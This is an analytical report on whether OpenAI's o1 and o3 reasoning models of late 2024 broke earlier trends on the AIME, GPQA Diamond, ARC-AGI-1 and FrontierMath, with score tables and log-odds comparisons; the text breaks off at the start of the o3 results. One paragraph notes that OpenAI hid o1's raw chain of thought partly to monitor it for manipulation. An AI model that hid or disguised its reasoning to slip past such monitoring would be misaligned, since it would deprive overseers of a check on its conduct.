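# Did the Reasoning Models of Late 2024 Break the Trend on Mathematics and Abstraction Benchmarks?

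## The four tests, their scores up to August 2024, and what would count as a break

In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. In December it announced a stronger successor, o3. Both scored far above earlier models on tests that researchers use to track progress in AI. Four of those tests provide most of the evidence: the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles; and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Language models had been improving on such tests for years, though, so a steady trend would also have produced higher scores. The question is whether o1 and o3 scored above the trend of earlier models and, if so, whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a lasting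 increase in the rate of progress.

### Conventional models, reasoning models and the cost of an answer

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. The leading models before o1, including OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), were conventional models, which answered more or less directly or wrote a short stretch of working first. This intermediate working is called a chain of thought. It helps because the model can build on lines it has already written, breaking one long calculation into a series of short ones.

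Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought and to use them well. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, that the model had learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, break a hard step into easier ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

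Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so do repeated attempts. One simple way to use more is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question 64 times and the tester takes the most frequent answer as final. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-4o, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 9.3% with a single attempt per problem to 13.4% with the vote, and the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 50.6% to 56.1%. Using 64 times the computation thus raised a conventional model's scores by four to six percentage points, at least with nothing better than a vote to choose among the attempts. Voting helps on questions where the right answer turns up more often than any one wrong answer, even if most attempts fail, but not on questions the model almost never gets right.

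### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour exam with 15 problems. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) organises it and invites students who have done well on its earlier contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. The MAA describes the AIME's questions as much more difficult than those on the earlier contests. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit.

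Contestants qualify for the exam by scoring, in recent years, in roughly the top 13 to 15% on the AMC 12 or the top 6 to 8% on the AMC 10. In 2024 their median score was 5 out of 15, or a third of the problems, on both of that year's papers, and the means were 5.9 and 5.5. The median has varied with the difficulty of the papers, from 4 in 2022 and 2023 to 6 in 2025 and 2026. Because that is a difference of 13 percentage points among humans, models' scores on different years' exams can't be compared directly. The two papers each year also have only 30 problems in total, so a single problem is worth more than three percentage points.

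AI developers turned to the AIME because easier tests no longer distinguished their models. According to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the best models solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, when researchers released it in 2021. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4o solved 60.3%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.7%.

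Few AIME scores are available from before September 2024. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's average as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, in the text of its post, and its single-attempt accuracy as 9.3% in the appendix. By either figure, the model solved one or two problems, while the median contestant solved five. OpenAI included no older model in that comparison, so it doesn't establish a trend. The closest earlier trend in competition mathematics is on MATH, where conventional models' scores were rising quickly. Any argument that o1 broke the trend on the AIME therefore has to rely on a trend from another source.

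### GPQA Diamond

Researchers from New York University, Anthropic and Meta introduced GPQA in 2023. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not easily turn up the answer. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Developers usually report results on the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Epoch AI (2024), a research institute that tracks AI progress, began publishing its own test runs in November 2024, with GPQA Diamond as one of its first two tests. Earlier scores came largely from the developers.

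The AI Index puts the human expert score at 81.3%, while the *GPQA* page in the UK government's library of evaluation software puts it at 69.7%, a gap of 23 questions. The difference matters because "better than a PhD" was one of the headline claims for o1. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs and reported that o1, at about 78%, had beaten them, so they must have scored lower than the experts behind the AI Index figure. Whether a model reaches "expert level" on this test therefore depends on which experts it is compared with.

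GPT-4 scored 38.8%, the best result of 2023 according to the AI Index. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored 50.6% on a single attempt, a gain of 12 points. Guessing makes that gain look smaller than it was. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives 18% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-4o, so by this crude estimate the share of questions answerable without guessing almost doubled. Real models rule out some options and guess among the others, so neither estimate is very reliable by itself. GPT-4o was also uneven across subjects, scoring 62% in biology and 60% in physics but only 40% in chemistry.

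This trend has only two points, both OpenAI models. GPT-4o was not the best conventional model by the end of August 2024, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on a composite of many tests. GPT-4o's 50.6% is therefore a lower bound on the frontier score, the best that any model had reached by that date.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, two months after o1, so no trend on it can predate the reasoning models, but the first results show where conventional models stood. The test consists of hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, in fields from number theory to algebraic geometry. No published solutions existed for developers to train on. OpenAI paid for part of the work and has access to some of the problems, which matters when OpenAI reports its own scores.

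The format resembles the AIME's in that each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's page for the 2026 version of the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code as it works and must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A model is very unlikely to guess the answer correctly. Epoch AI gives a working time for people instead of a score, so "human level" on FrontierMath has no percentage. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days.

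The launch scores in the AI Index are close to zero. xAI's Grok 2 Beta solved none of the problems, GPT-4o solved 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2% each. OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version of o1, solved 1%, so the first reasoning model released to the public did no better here than its conventional rivals. The test has a few hundred problems, so the difference between 1% and 2% is a handful of questions. Scores this low also can't be used to measure a trend, because a model could get much better at mathematics and still fail nearly every problem if even the easiest ones were slightly too hard for it.

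In June 2026 Epoch AI published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in the early version. Even a perfect solver would probably have lost marks on it. These errors hardly affect a score of 2%, but they will matter for high scores.

### ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the set, later named ARC-AGI-1, which has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours per cell. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so guessing is hopeless. The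 puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

The 1,000 tasks consist of 400 easy public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks and 200 hidden tasks. Competitions in which programs run without internet access use a private set of 100 hidden tasks. The other 100 form a semi-private set for testing commercial models, whose owners could in principle record the questions when a tester submits them. On a set of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move a mid-range score by five points.

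Published human baselines vary more than those for any of the other three tests:

- Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet and colleagues report.
- LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people and found an average of 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks.
- An earlier study on a subset of tasks, which *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites, put people at 84%.

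Most of this spread probably comes from who took the test and which tasks they got. Chollet and colleagues also cite a study in which 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of ten paid online workers. So at least some people can solve nearly any given puzzle, but the average person misses about a third of the harder ones.

The history of scores on ARC-AGI-1 contains two separate trends. The first is for language models on their own, given the puzzle as text, with the answer read directly from their output. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, put GPT-4 near 0% and GPT-4o at 5%, and counted four years from 0% to 5%. That account is selective, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% on the same semi-private tasks with the same prompt. On the public evaluation tasks, GPT-4o scored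 9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V* reports that several groups had already seen 10 to 12% from language models on subsets of the corpus by 2023, presumably because those subsets were easier. Conventional models were still bad at these puzzles in the summer of 2024, but the best of them scored some way above 5%.

Purpose-built systems had been doing much better all along. The first competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. Its program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations and kept those that turned the example inputs into the example outputs. This method is limited because the number of combinations grows very quickly as rules get longer. Still, the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, which led Chollet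 and colleagues to conclude that a large part of the set was too open to brute force to be informative about intelligence.

By the end of 2023 the record was 33%, held by MindsAI, a team that had pioneered test-time training. This method briefly trains a language model further on each new puzzle's examples before asking it for the answer. When the ARC Prize 2024 competition closed on November 10, 2024, MindsAI had reached 55.5% but could not claim a prize because it kept its method private. The ARChitects won among the teams that published their code, scoring 53.5%, also with test-time training. Entries had to attempt all 100 private tasks in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, at a computing cost of about $10. So a small team could solve more than half of the private tasks on that budget five or six weeks before OpenAI announced o3. The later records may be slightly too high, because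 organisers had reported some 10,000 scores on the private set to participants over four competitions, and each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, connected the two trends in June 2024. His *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes asking GPT-4o to write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle to carry out the hidden rule. His software ran each program on the puzzle's examples and used the results to choose among them. The prompts contained worked examples of careful step-by-step reasoning, and he had the model revise some of its failed programs. This method scored 50% on the public test set. ARC Prize records that it scored 43% on the semi-private tasks with 2,048 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o scored 5% when it had to answer directly.

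Readers commenting on Greenblatt's post objected that his score might not be a record, since an earlier system had scored 52% on the public tasks, though only 34% on the private ones. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have claimed the state of the art had he known about that system. Another objection was that the public puzzles are on the internet and GPT-4o had almost certainly seen them in training. His official scores of 42% on the public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones are good evidence that memorization does not explain his result. The objection most relevant to the trend was that the result depended partly on human work. Greenblatt had designed a procedure specifically for the benchmark, over about six days and at a cost of around $40,000, and it would not carry over to other problems. He accepted some of the credit but pointed out that the procedure would not have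 worked without GPT-4o or a model as good.

This disagreement is hard to settle because both sides have a point. GPT-4o could already write a correct program at least some of the time, but it lacked a way to try many ideas and recognise the good one, which Greenblatt supplied from outside. Chollet and colleagues concluded that any score for a method that can search must be reported with its compute budget. They estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so their estimate implies that each doubling of computation adds a little under three percentage points.

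### The talk of a slowdown

Chollet and colleagues wrote that progress towards artificial general intelligence "had stalled" between 2020 and early 2024. In their view, systems grew larger and memorised more, but their ability to deal with something new stayed about the same. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold over those years, while the best ARC-AGI score stayed around 34%.

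That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the record of 33 or 34% did not come from the big models that developers were scaling up. Language models on their own are the relevant test of scaling, and their scores rose from 0% to 14%, which is poor but still an improvement. The argument also holds only if ARC-AGI-1 measures generality and tests like GPQA do not. Someone who rejects that premise can point to steady improvement on GPQA and MATH over the same period.

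The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, partly supports the pessimists. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By its estimates, GPT-4 reached 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 fifteen months later, a gain of about three points a year. Epoch AI estimates that conventional models gained six points a year over the longer period to early 2025. Progress in the months before o1 was therefore slow even for conventional models, although the estimates are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1).

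| Model | Release | AIME 2024, one attempt | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-1, direct answer | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 38.8% | near 0% | – | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3% | 50.6% | 5% | 1% (August version) | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | – | 14% | 2% (October version) | 130.0 |
| Source | | OpenAI | AI Index, OpenAI | ARC Prize, Chollet and colleagues | AI Index | Epoch AI |

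A dash means none of these sources gives a score for that pair. The many missing scores are a reason for caution about "the trend" on any single test.

### What would count as a break

Suppose that the frontier score *y* had been rising along a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time and *b* the yearly rate. At time *t*₀ something new arrives, and from then on

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀).

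The term *c* is a level shift. It raises the score once, and progress then continues at the old rate, a fixed distance above the old line. The term *d* is a slope change. It changes the yearly rate from *b* to *b* + *d*, so the distance from the old line keeps growing. Both can happen together. If *c* is positive and *d* is negative, the new method brings forward gains that would have come later, and the gap to the old line eventually closes.

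A level shift and a slope change are hard to tell apart early on. If the old rate is six points a year, a level shift of eight points and a slope increase of eight points a year would both put the frontier eight points above the old trend after one year. After two years, the gap would still be eight points with the level shift but sixteen with the slope change. These figures match Epoch AI's later estimates of 14 points a year for the frontier since o1 and six for conventional models. In December 2024, with three months of data, nobody could have said which kind of change had occurred.

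Test scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress can look uneven on a chart of raw percentages. A hypothetical series of models that starts at 5% and improves by the same amount every year, in a sense defined below, would have yearly scores of 5, 13, 28, 51, 74, 89 and 96%. These scores rise slowly at first, fastest around the third year, and slowly again at the end. Someone who saw only part of the chart could mistake the middle for a breakthrough or the end for a plateau.

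The "same amount" in that example is one unit of log-odds. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds 0, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has +2.94. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75, about as much as going from 50% to 68%. On this scale the imaginary series is a straight line, and a real break would show up as a jump or a bend.

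Log-odds have weaknesses on these four tests. A score of 0% has no log-odds, so GPT-3's result on ARC-AGI-1 and Grok 2 Beta's on FrontierMath must be left out. Near zero, the scale magnifies noise. Going from 1% to 2% on FrontierMath can take only a few lucky problems, but it counts for about as much as going from a third to a half. On GPQA Diamond, guessing alone scores about 25%, so the plain formula understates gains at the low end. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the log-odds rose by 0.48 on raw scores but by 0.83 after correcting for guessing. Log-odds also correct only for the distortion at the ends of the scale, not for a test's other peculiarities. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, the scores of a steadily improving series will rise through the middle of the scale even faster than in the example.

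To judge whether a new model breaks the trend, it is better to compare it with the best conventional model available at the same date, on the same questions and with the same number of attempts. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its own previous model, which is a natural choice for showing what a new training method adds. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o1-preview scored 18%, which is 13 points above GPT-4o but only four above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the public evaluation tasks, it tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 21%. Both scores were far below the 43% that Greenblatt got with GPT-4o. Conventional models also improved in the autumn of 2024. On the ECI, o1-preview scored 135.8 in September, nearly six points above the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic's October update of that model, still a conventional one, reached 134.3.

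## September 2024: o1 on competition mathematics and graduate science questions

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model in the same series. The same day it published scores for the full o1, which was still in development and did not become available to the public until December. These are the most widely quoted scores. In the release post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad and that the new reasoning model had solved 83%. The exam was the AIME, and both figures came from a majority vote over 64 attempts. The released o1-preview scored 57% by the same method.

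### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI described o1's training in a few sentences. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process was highly data-efficient. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the final answer, no matter how long the working is. OpenAI did not confirm that it graded o1's attempts this way.

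The announcement also had two charts of o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, one against the computation spent on training and one against the computation spent on answering. In both, accuracy rose smoothly with computation on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI said that the limits on scaling up this approach differ substantially from those on scaling up ordinary training on text. If that is right, developers had gained a second way to raise scores, which is a reason to expect a slope change and not only a level shift. But the charts cover one model on one exam, and OpenAI disclosed no amounts of computation, so outsiders couldn't tell how much further the approach could scale.

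OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary, and outsiders could read the raw text only in a few examples in the announcement. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model can write freely. It therefore did not train the chain of thought to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to read the unfiltered result.

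OpenAI also did not disclose the model's size or the problems it trained on. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) described the training data only in general terms: public web data, including reasoning data and scientific literature, and non-public data from partnerships, such as paywalled content and specialised archives. When OpenAI released the full o1, the new system card opened with the same one-sentence account of reinforcement learning as before.

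OpenAI did not disclose whether it had built o1 on top of GPT-4o, or how the two models' training data differed, which limits what a comparison between them can prove. A gap between their scores on science questions could come partly from broader training data. Researchers had to guess at o1's method from its results. In a thread that van Doorn (2024) opened on a theorem-proving forum the day o1 was announced, Jason Rute called the approach "very reminiscent" of what works for computer-checked proofs, where a system searches among many attempts and learns from its successes.

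### The scores

OpenAI's results for the three models, in percent, were as follows.

| Test | Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | majority vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,000 attempts, re-ranked | – | – | about 93 |
| GPQA Diamond | one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | majority vote of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
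| GPQA biology | one attempt | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| GPQA chemistry | one attempt | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| GPQA physics | one attempt | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| MATH | one attempt | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU | one attempt | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. For the re-ranked AIME score, OpenAI used a separately trained scoring function to rate 1,000 attempts at each problem and pick the answer.

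GPT-4o solved about three of the 30 problems on the two 2024 papers with one attempt per problem. The full o1 solved 22 with one attempt, 25 with the vote and nearly 28 with re-ranking. Only the re-ranked score, 13.9 out of 15, supports OpenAI's claim that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States. With a single attempt, o1 averaged 11.1, still more than twice the median contestant's 5.

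o1's gains on GPQA Diamond differed greatly by subject. The majority-vote percentages fit a split of 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions, which adds up to the full 198. With that split, o1 averaged about 29 more correct answers per attempt than GPT-4o in physics, 23 more in chemistry and only one or two more in biology.

The same arithmetic suggests a mistake in OpenAI's table. Its subject scores for o1-preview under majority voting add up to 74%, but the table lists 78.3%, slightly above the full o1. The subject scores for the full o1 add up to 78.3%, so a number was probably entered in the wrong column. The single-attempt scores add up correctly, and the rest of the comparison relies on those.

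OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

### How large the gains were on a common scale

o1 outscored GPT-4o by 65 percentage points on the AIME, 35 on MATH, 27 on GPQA and 3 on MMLU. GPT-4o's scores on these tests differed widely, and its MMLU score left little room for improvement, so log-odds allow a fairer comparison of the gains.

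On the AIME, GPT-4o's odds of a right answer were 0.093/0.907, or 0.103, and o1's were 0.744/0.256, or 2.91. The odds rose by a factor of 28, a gain of 3.3 in natural log-odds. The gains on the other tests, calculated the same way and corrected for guessing where the test is multiple-choice, are as follows.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds multiplied by | Gain in log-odds | Gain corrected for guessing |
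|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28 | 3.3 | – |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12 | 2.5 | – |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 50.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After the correction, o1 scores 70% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scores 34%, which raises the gain from 1.2 to 1.5. That is still less than half of the AIME gain. The correction hardly affects MMLU, where both models scored far above chance.

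The gain was largest in mathematics, with physics close behind. That makes sense if working at length helps most with problems that take many steps of calculation and least with questions that depend on knowing a fact. The biology result fits this explanation but is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from 19 questions. Gains also varied within mathematics. On MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about images, o1 scored 73.9% to GPT-4o's 63.8%, a gain of only 0.5 in log-odds.

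The gain on MATH is less certain than the gain on the AIME because OpenAI's baseline for GPT-4o looks low. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, lists GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH, which is 16 points higher. Anthropic took that number from OpenAI's launch of the model. According to notes in *simple-evals-continue*, a copy of OpenAI's testing software, OpenAI switched to a version called MATH-500 for o1 and later models. But a random set of 500 problems should shift a score by only about two points, so the prompt or the grading probably differed as well. With 76.6% as the baseline, the gain on MATH falls from 2.5 to 1.7. That is still larger than the gain on GPQA, but only slightly if the GPQA scores are corrected for guessing.

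### Comparing o1 with the best conventional models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another conventional model, scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA. Anthropic reported 59.4% on GPQA Diamond with one attempt per question. Measured against that score instead of GPT-4o's, o1's lead is about a third smaller, falling from 27 points to 18, and the corrected gain in log-odds falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Claude also reached 67.2% with five worked examples in the prompt and a vote among 32 attempts.

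Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the October update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, which would cut o1's lead to 12 points. Epoch AI could not reproduce that score and averaged 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. It attributed the difference to test settings that developers often don't publish.

Epoch AI ran the models itself with nearly the same prompt for each, so its results are useful for comparing OpenAI's two September models with their conventional rivals. The comparison below covers GPQA Diamond and the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH.

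| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | 46% |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 61% | 81% |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 70% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (update) | September 24, 2024 | 58% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | October 22, 2024 | 58% | 53% |

These runs by Epoch AI confirm most of OpenAI's results. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o on GPQA was 21 points, against 23 in OpenAI's table. But on MATH Level 5, a conventional model from Google came within one point of o1-preview 12 days after o1-preview's release. The clear outlier in mathematics was o1-mini, which beat the more expensive o1-preview by 13 points but scored nine points lower on GPQA. OpenAI had described o1-mini as suited to tasks that need reasoning without broad knowledge of the world, and these scores support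 that description. They also suggest that the new training could lift a small model past larger ones in mathematics.

Epoch AI's tests provide an indirect check on the 77.3% that OpenAI reported for the full o1 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured 71.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and found that it scored four points below o1, so o1 must have scored about 76% in its tests. Epoch AI later compared its own GPQA results for eight other leading models with the scores their developers reported, and every pair agreed within three points. That agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI's number was inflated.

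On the AIME, comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o makes little difference. Anthropic measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 9.6% on the 2024 papers, almost the same as GPT-4o. Anthropic's October table also shows the trend on this exam, which was missing when o1 came out. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored 7.9%, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%. The gain is 0.8 in log-odds in just under eight months, or about 1.2 a year. At that pace, conventional models would have reached o1's 74.4% around the beginning of 2027, more than two years after OpenAI reported it.

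This estimate is rough because the rise from 7.9% to 16.0% amounts to between two and three problems. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also trained on data up to April 2024, two months after the exam, so some of their improvement could come from having seen the problems. If so, the true trend would be slower and o1's lead over it longer.

### The conditions of the test

The 2024 papers have only 30 problems. If they were a random draw from a large pool of similar problems, a model with a true ability of 74% would score between roughly 58% and 90% on most draws. That range is too wide for small differences to be meaningful, including most of the gap between o1's single attempt and its majority vote. The main result still holds, since GPT-4o solved three problems and o1 solved 22.

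The problems had also been on the internet for seven months. OpenAI's account of o1's data described filters for personal information and harmful content, but none for test questions. Suspicion that models had been trained on the questions grew after they were tested on the 2025 exam. Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark*, an independent set of tests, notes that models did significantly better on the 2024 papers than on the 2025 ones. The human median rose from 5 to 6 in 2025, so harder problems are an unlikely explanation. Exposure to the questions may well have raised some 2024 scores by several points, but GPT-4o's single-digit score shows that publication did not make the problems easy for every model.

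OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal setting for test-time compute unless it stated otherwise, and did not disclose how much computation that setting used. The table therefore shows the best the model could do, and users of the finished product might get worse results. In the September system card, OpenAI warned that the exact performance of the version in use could vary slightly with later updates.

The full o1 was not available until December, so its September scores are also a little early for a trend line dated by public release. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the full o1 at 142.7 and the best conventional model of December, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2. Conventional models gained six points a year, so o1's lead of 7.5 points equals about 15 months of progress. That is a large jump, though well short of the two years or more on the AIME.

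### Early reactions

Outside tests gave mixed results. The best known verdict came from the mathematician Terence Tao, who, as The Stack reported, compared working with the new model on difficult problems to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He considered earlier models closer to an incompetent one, and the new one still struggled with the most advanced research tasks. The phrase spread widely, and Tao later objected to how people read it. He told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* in an October interview, which the UCLA Faculty Association (2024) reposted, that he had not meant the model equalled a graduate student in every respect.

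Some sceptics tested o1 on new or less familiar problems:

- Ernest Davis of New York University had written 105 science and mathematics problems with Scott Aaronson in 2023, to test GPT-4 with added tools. When Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave them to o1-preview, it often stumbled on those that needed spatial reasoning.
- *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* (2024) set problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad beside a private collection of similar difficulty. Its results on private problems were less impressive than OpenAI's claims had led the researchers to expect.
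- An early hands-on test in From the New World's *OpenAI's o1 "Strawberry"* used problems from a Harvard–MIT student competition. The model solved one combinatorics problem and failed two others. It also got the right answer to a yes-or-no question with a badly wrong proof.

None of these contradicts the AIME result. Olympiad problems are much harder than AIME problems and call for proofs, so a model can do well on the AIME and still do poorly on them. Davis's problems were not entirely unseen, because he and Aaronson had published them with answers the year before. The wrong proof is the most telling of the three, though it is a single case. The AIME and GPQA are marked only on the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still gets credit.

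By contrast, *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reported a near-perfect result for o1-preview on the Dutch national school-leaving exam in mathematics. It used this exam partly out of concern that a model can pass multiple-choice tests by recalling answers. The exam is easier than the AIME, so the result is better evidence of reliability on ordinary school mathematics than of the 74% AIME score. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, according to its updated announcement, so outsiders can no longer repeat any of these tests.

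The early evidence on abstraction was much less favourable. o1-preview's results on ARC-AGI-1 were modest, only tying with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks, and ARC Prize asked what could explain the contrast with o1's AIME scores. Part of the contrast came from comparing different models, since ARC Prize could test only the preview, while the best AIME scores belonged to the full o1. But even o1-preview had scored nearly five times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME.

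Anthropic left o1 out of its October tables, saying that the models' extensive computation before responding made them difficult to compare with typical models. In *o1 Turns Pro*, a December review of the full model, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it was "cheating, in a sense" to set o1 beside models that used less computation, but added that "progress is progress". Both positions are reasonable. Anyone who wants to know what the best available system can do should count o1's score in full, but someone asking whether the model had become more capable for a given amount of computation needs to know how much each answer used, which OpenAI had not published.

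## December 2024: o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

ARC Prize had already published one measure of the extra computation that o1-preview used. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), posted the day after the model's release, reported that o1-preview took 70 hours to attempt the 400 public evaluation tasks, 140 times as long as the 30 minutes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took, and scored no better than Claude. The same post gives average times per task of 4.2 minutes for o1-preview and 0.3 minutes for the two conventional models, a ratio of 14. Delays between requests, and running several puzzles at once, could explain the difference between the two ratios.

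ARC Prize thought that o1 had learned to reuse familiar patterns of reasoning, where earlier models had reused familiar answers. On this view, o1 would do well on tests that reward well-known methods and badly on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle needs a new one. The full o1 complicated that explanation in December. In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), ARC Prize listed its semi-private scores at the three settings for reasoning effort:

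| o1 setting | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| Medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| High | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

The same model gained more than 14 points by writing three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so part of what had looked like an inability to reason in new ways was a shortage of computation. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, put o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, at about 50%. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI quoted Knoop's list of scores in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). The list mixes public and semi-private results, so the 50% is only a rough guide. Still, reasoning models had gone from 18% to between 35% and 50% in three months, before anyone outside OpenAI and ARC Prize had seen a score for o3.

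### The test

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 results at the announcement. ARC Prize had tested o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model made six attempts at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other, which took about 172 times as much computation. The prompt was a plain instruction to find the rule that turns the input grids into the output grids.

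| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
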